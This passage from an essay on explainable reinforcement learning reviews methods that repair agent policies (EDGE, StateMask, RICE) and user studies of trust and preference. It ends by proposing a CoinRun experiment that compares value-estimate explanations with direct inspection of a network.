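Still, only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars spotted the problem. The fault was in the forecasts and not necessarily in the actions, since the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative. A developer who wanted accurate value estimates would want to fix it, while one who cared only about good play might leave it alone.

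Other methods make the repair automatically. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions, and to identify the time steps that contribute most to the prediction. If the robot falls down a staircase, the decisive step may be the turn at the junction several steps earlier. The agent can then try other actions at that step and keep any that lead to a better result. Guo and colleagues corrected policy errors this way, and also used the explanations to find weaknesses and defend against attacks.

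Two later methods develop the idea. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to decide when a random action can replace the agent's without changing the final reward. The steps where that network leaves the agent in control are the important ones. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resumes training from a mixture of ordinary starting states and states that an explanation method marks as critical, so the agent gets more practice where its choices matter.

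These methods judge the importance of a step by the outcome, not by the agent's own value estimates, so a bad critic doesn't distort their results. A method that learns from falls can find a dangerous turn that HIGHLIGHTS would skip.

A successful repair is stronger evidence than a high rating from a reader if the repair is compared with retraining from randomly chosen states. More training often improves an agent wherever it starts, so only the extra improvement over that comparison can be attributed to the explanation. A repair can also succeed without anyone understanding the agent's decision. The program can identify the junction as important without identifying whether the robot turned left because it overlooked the staircase or because it was heading for a charging point. Editing the network, as in the CoinRun study, can test such a cause directly.

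### Trust and preference

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust an agent or like an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) sensibly measures these separately from understanding. Its participants watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, predicted what it would do next, and later filled in a trust questionnaire. One of its hypotheses was that people who understand an agent's strategies better will trust it more, although people who come to understand a bad agent should trust it less.

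Suppose the robot turns the right way at 80 of 100 junctions. Someone who always relies on it gets 80 right. Someone with a good explanation relies on it at 70 of those 80 junctions and at 5 of the other 20, and otherwise sends it the opposite way. That person relies on the robot at only 75 junctions but gets 70 + 15 = 85 right, so the explanation has improved the decisions while reducing trust in the robot.

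To measure correct trust, a study has to include good and bad decisions, or good and bad agents, and check whether people rely on the right ones. HIGHLIGHTS passes this kind of test when people pick the better Pacman agent. The trust ratings in the two MsPacman studies can't measure correct trust because they concern a single tree. An average rating of 4 would be too high if that tree were a poor surrogate and reasonable if it were a good one.

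*CausalXRL* (2026) relies on ratings in the same way. Its participants rated explanations based on local causal models 4.75 on average for being reliable, meaning consistent with the agents' strategies, and 4.38 for giving them confidence. All the averages are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were only eight participants. People who learned about an agent's strategy mainly from the explanation also cannot easily judge whether the two match, so their ratings show only that they found the explanation convincing.

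People may also not strongly prefer the explanation that helps them perform better. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two kinds of summary of how several agents work together. They answered questions about coordination better with the new summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. They may have been used to the older format, which looked like a flowchart.

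Septon and colleagues also found that people who saw reward bars identified the agent's priorities better than people who watched videos, yet were no more confident or satisfied. In Pacman, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for all three groups with an explanation, and 4.93 for the group with random videos. These ratings did not reflect the advantage of the bars over HIGHLIGHTS videos, so someone who used them to choose a method could easily choose the less useful one.

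### Outputs compared with direct inspection

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues comes closest to comparing output-based explanations with direct inspection. It used reward bars, which showed the agent's own outputs, and saliency maps, which the researchers made by altering objects in the input and measuring how the outputs changed. Both covered the same 14 decisions by the same agent.

Reward bars had a significant effect on people's descriptions and saliency maps narrowly missed significance, but the difference between those p-values isn't evidence that either explanation works better. The maps explained the agent's Q-values and covered only its input. Because this agent acted on its Q-values, the experiment couldn't test what happens when readable outputs point to the wrong cause.

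No published study seems to have compared how well value estimates or action probabilities help people with how well evidence from a network's activations or weights does, for the same agent and task. A good test would use the CoinRun agent. One group could see its value estimate at each point of the training levels, and another could see how its actions change when researchers edit its features. Both groups would then predict what the agent does when it can walk through the end wall. People who took the peak in the value estimate for the agent's goal would wrongly expect it to stop there.
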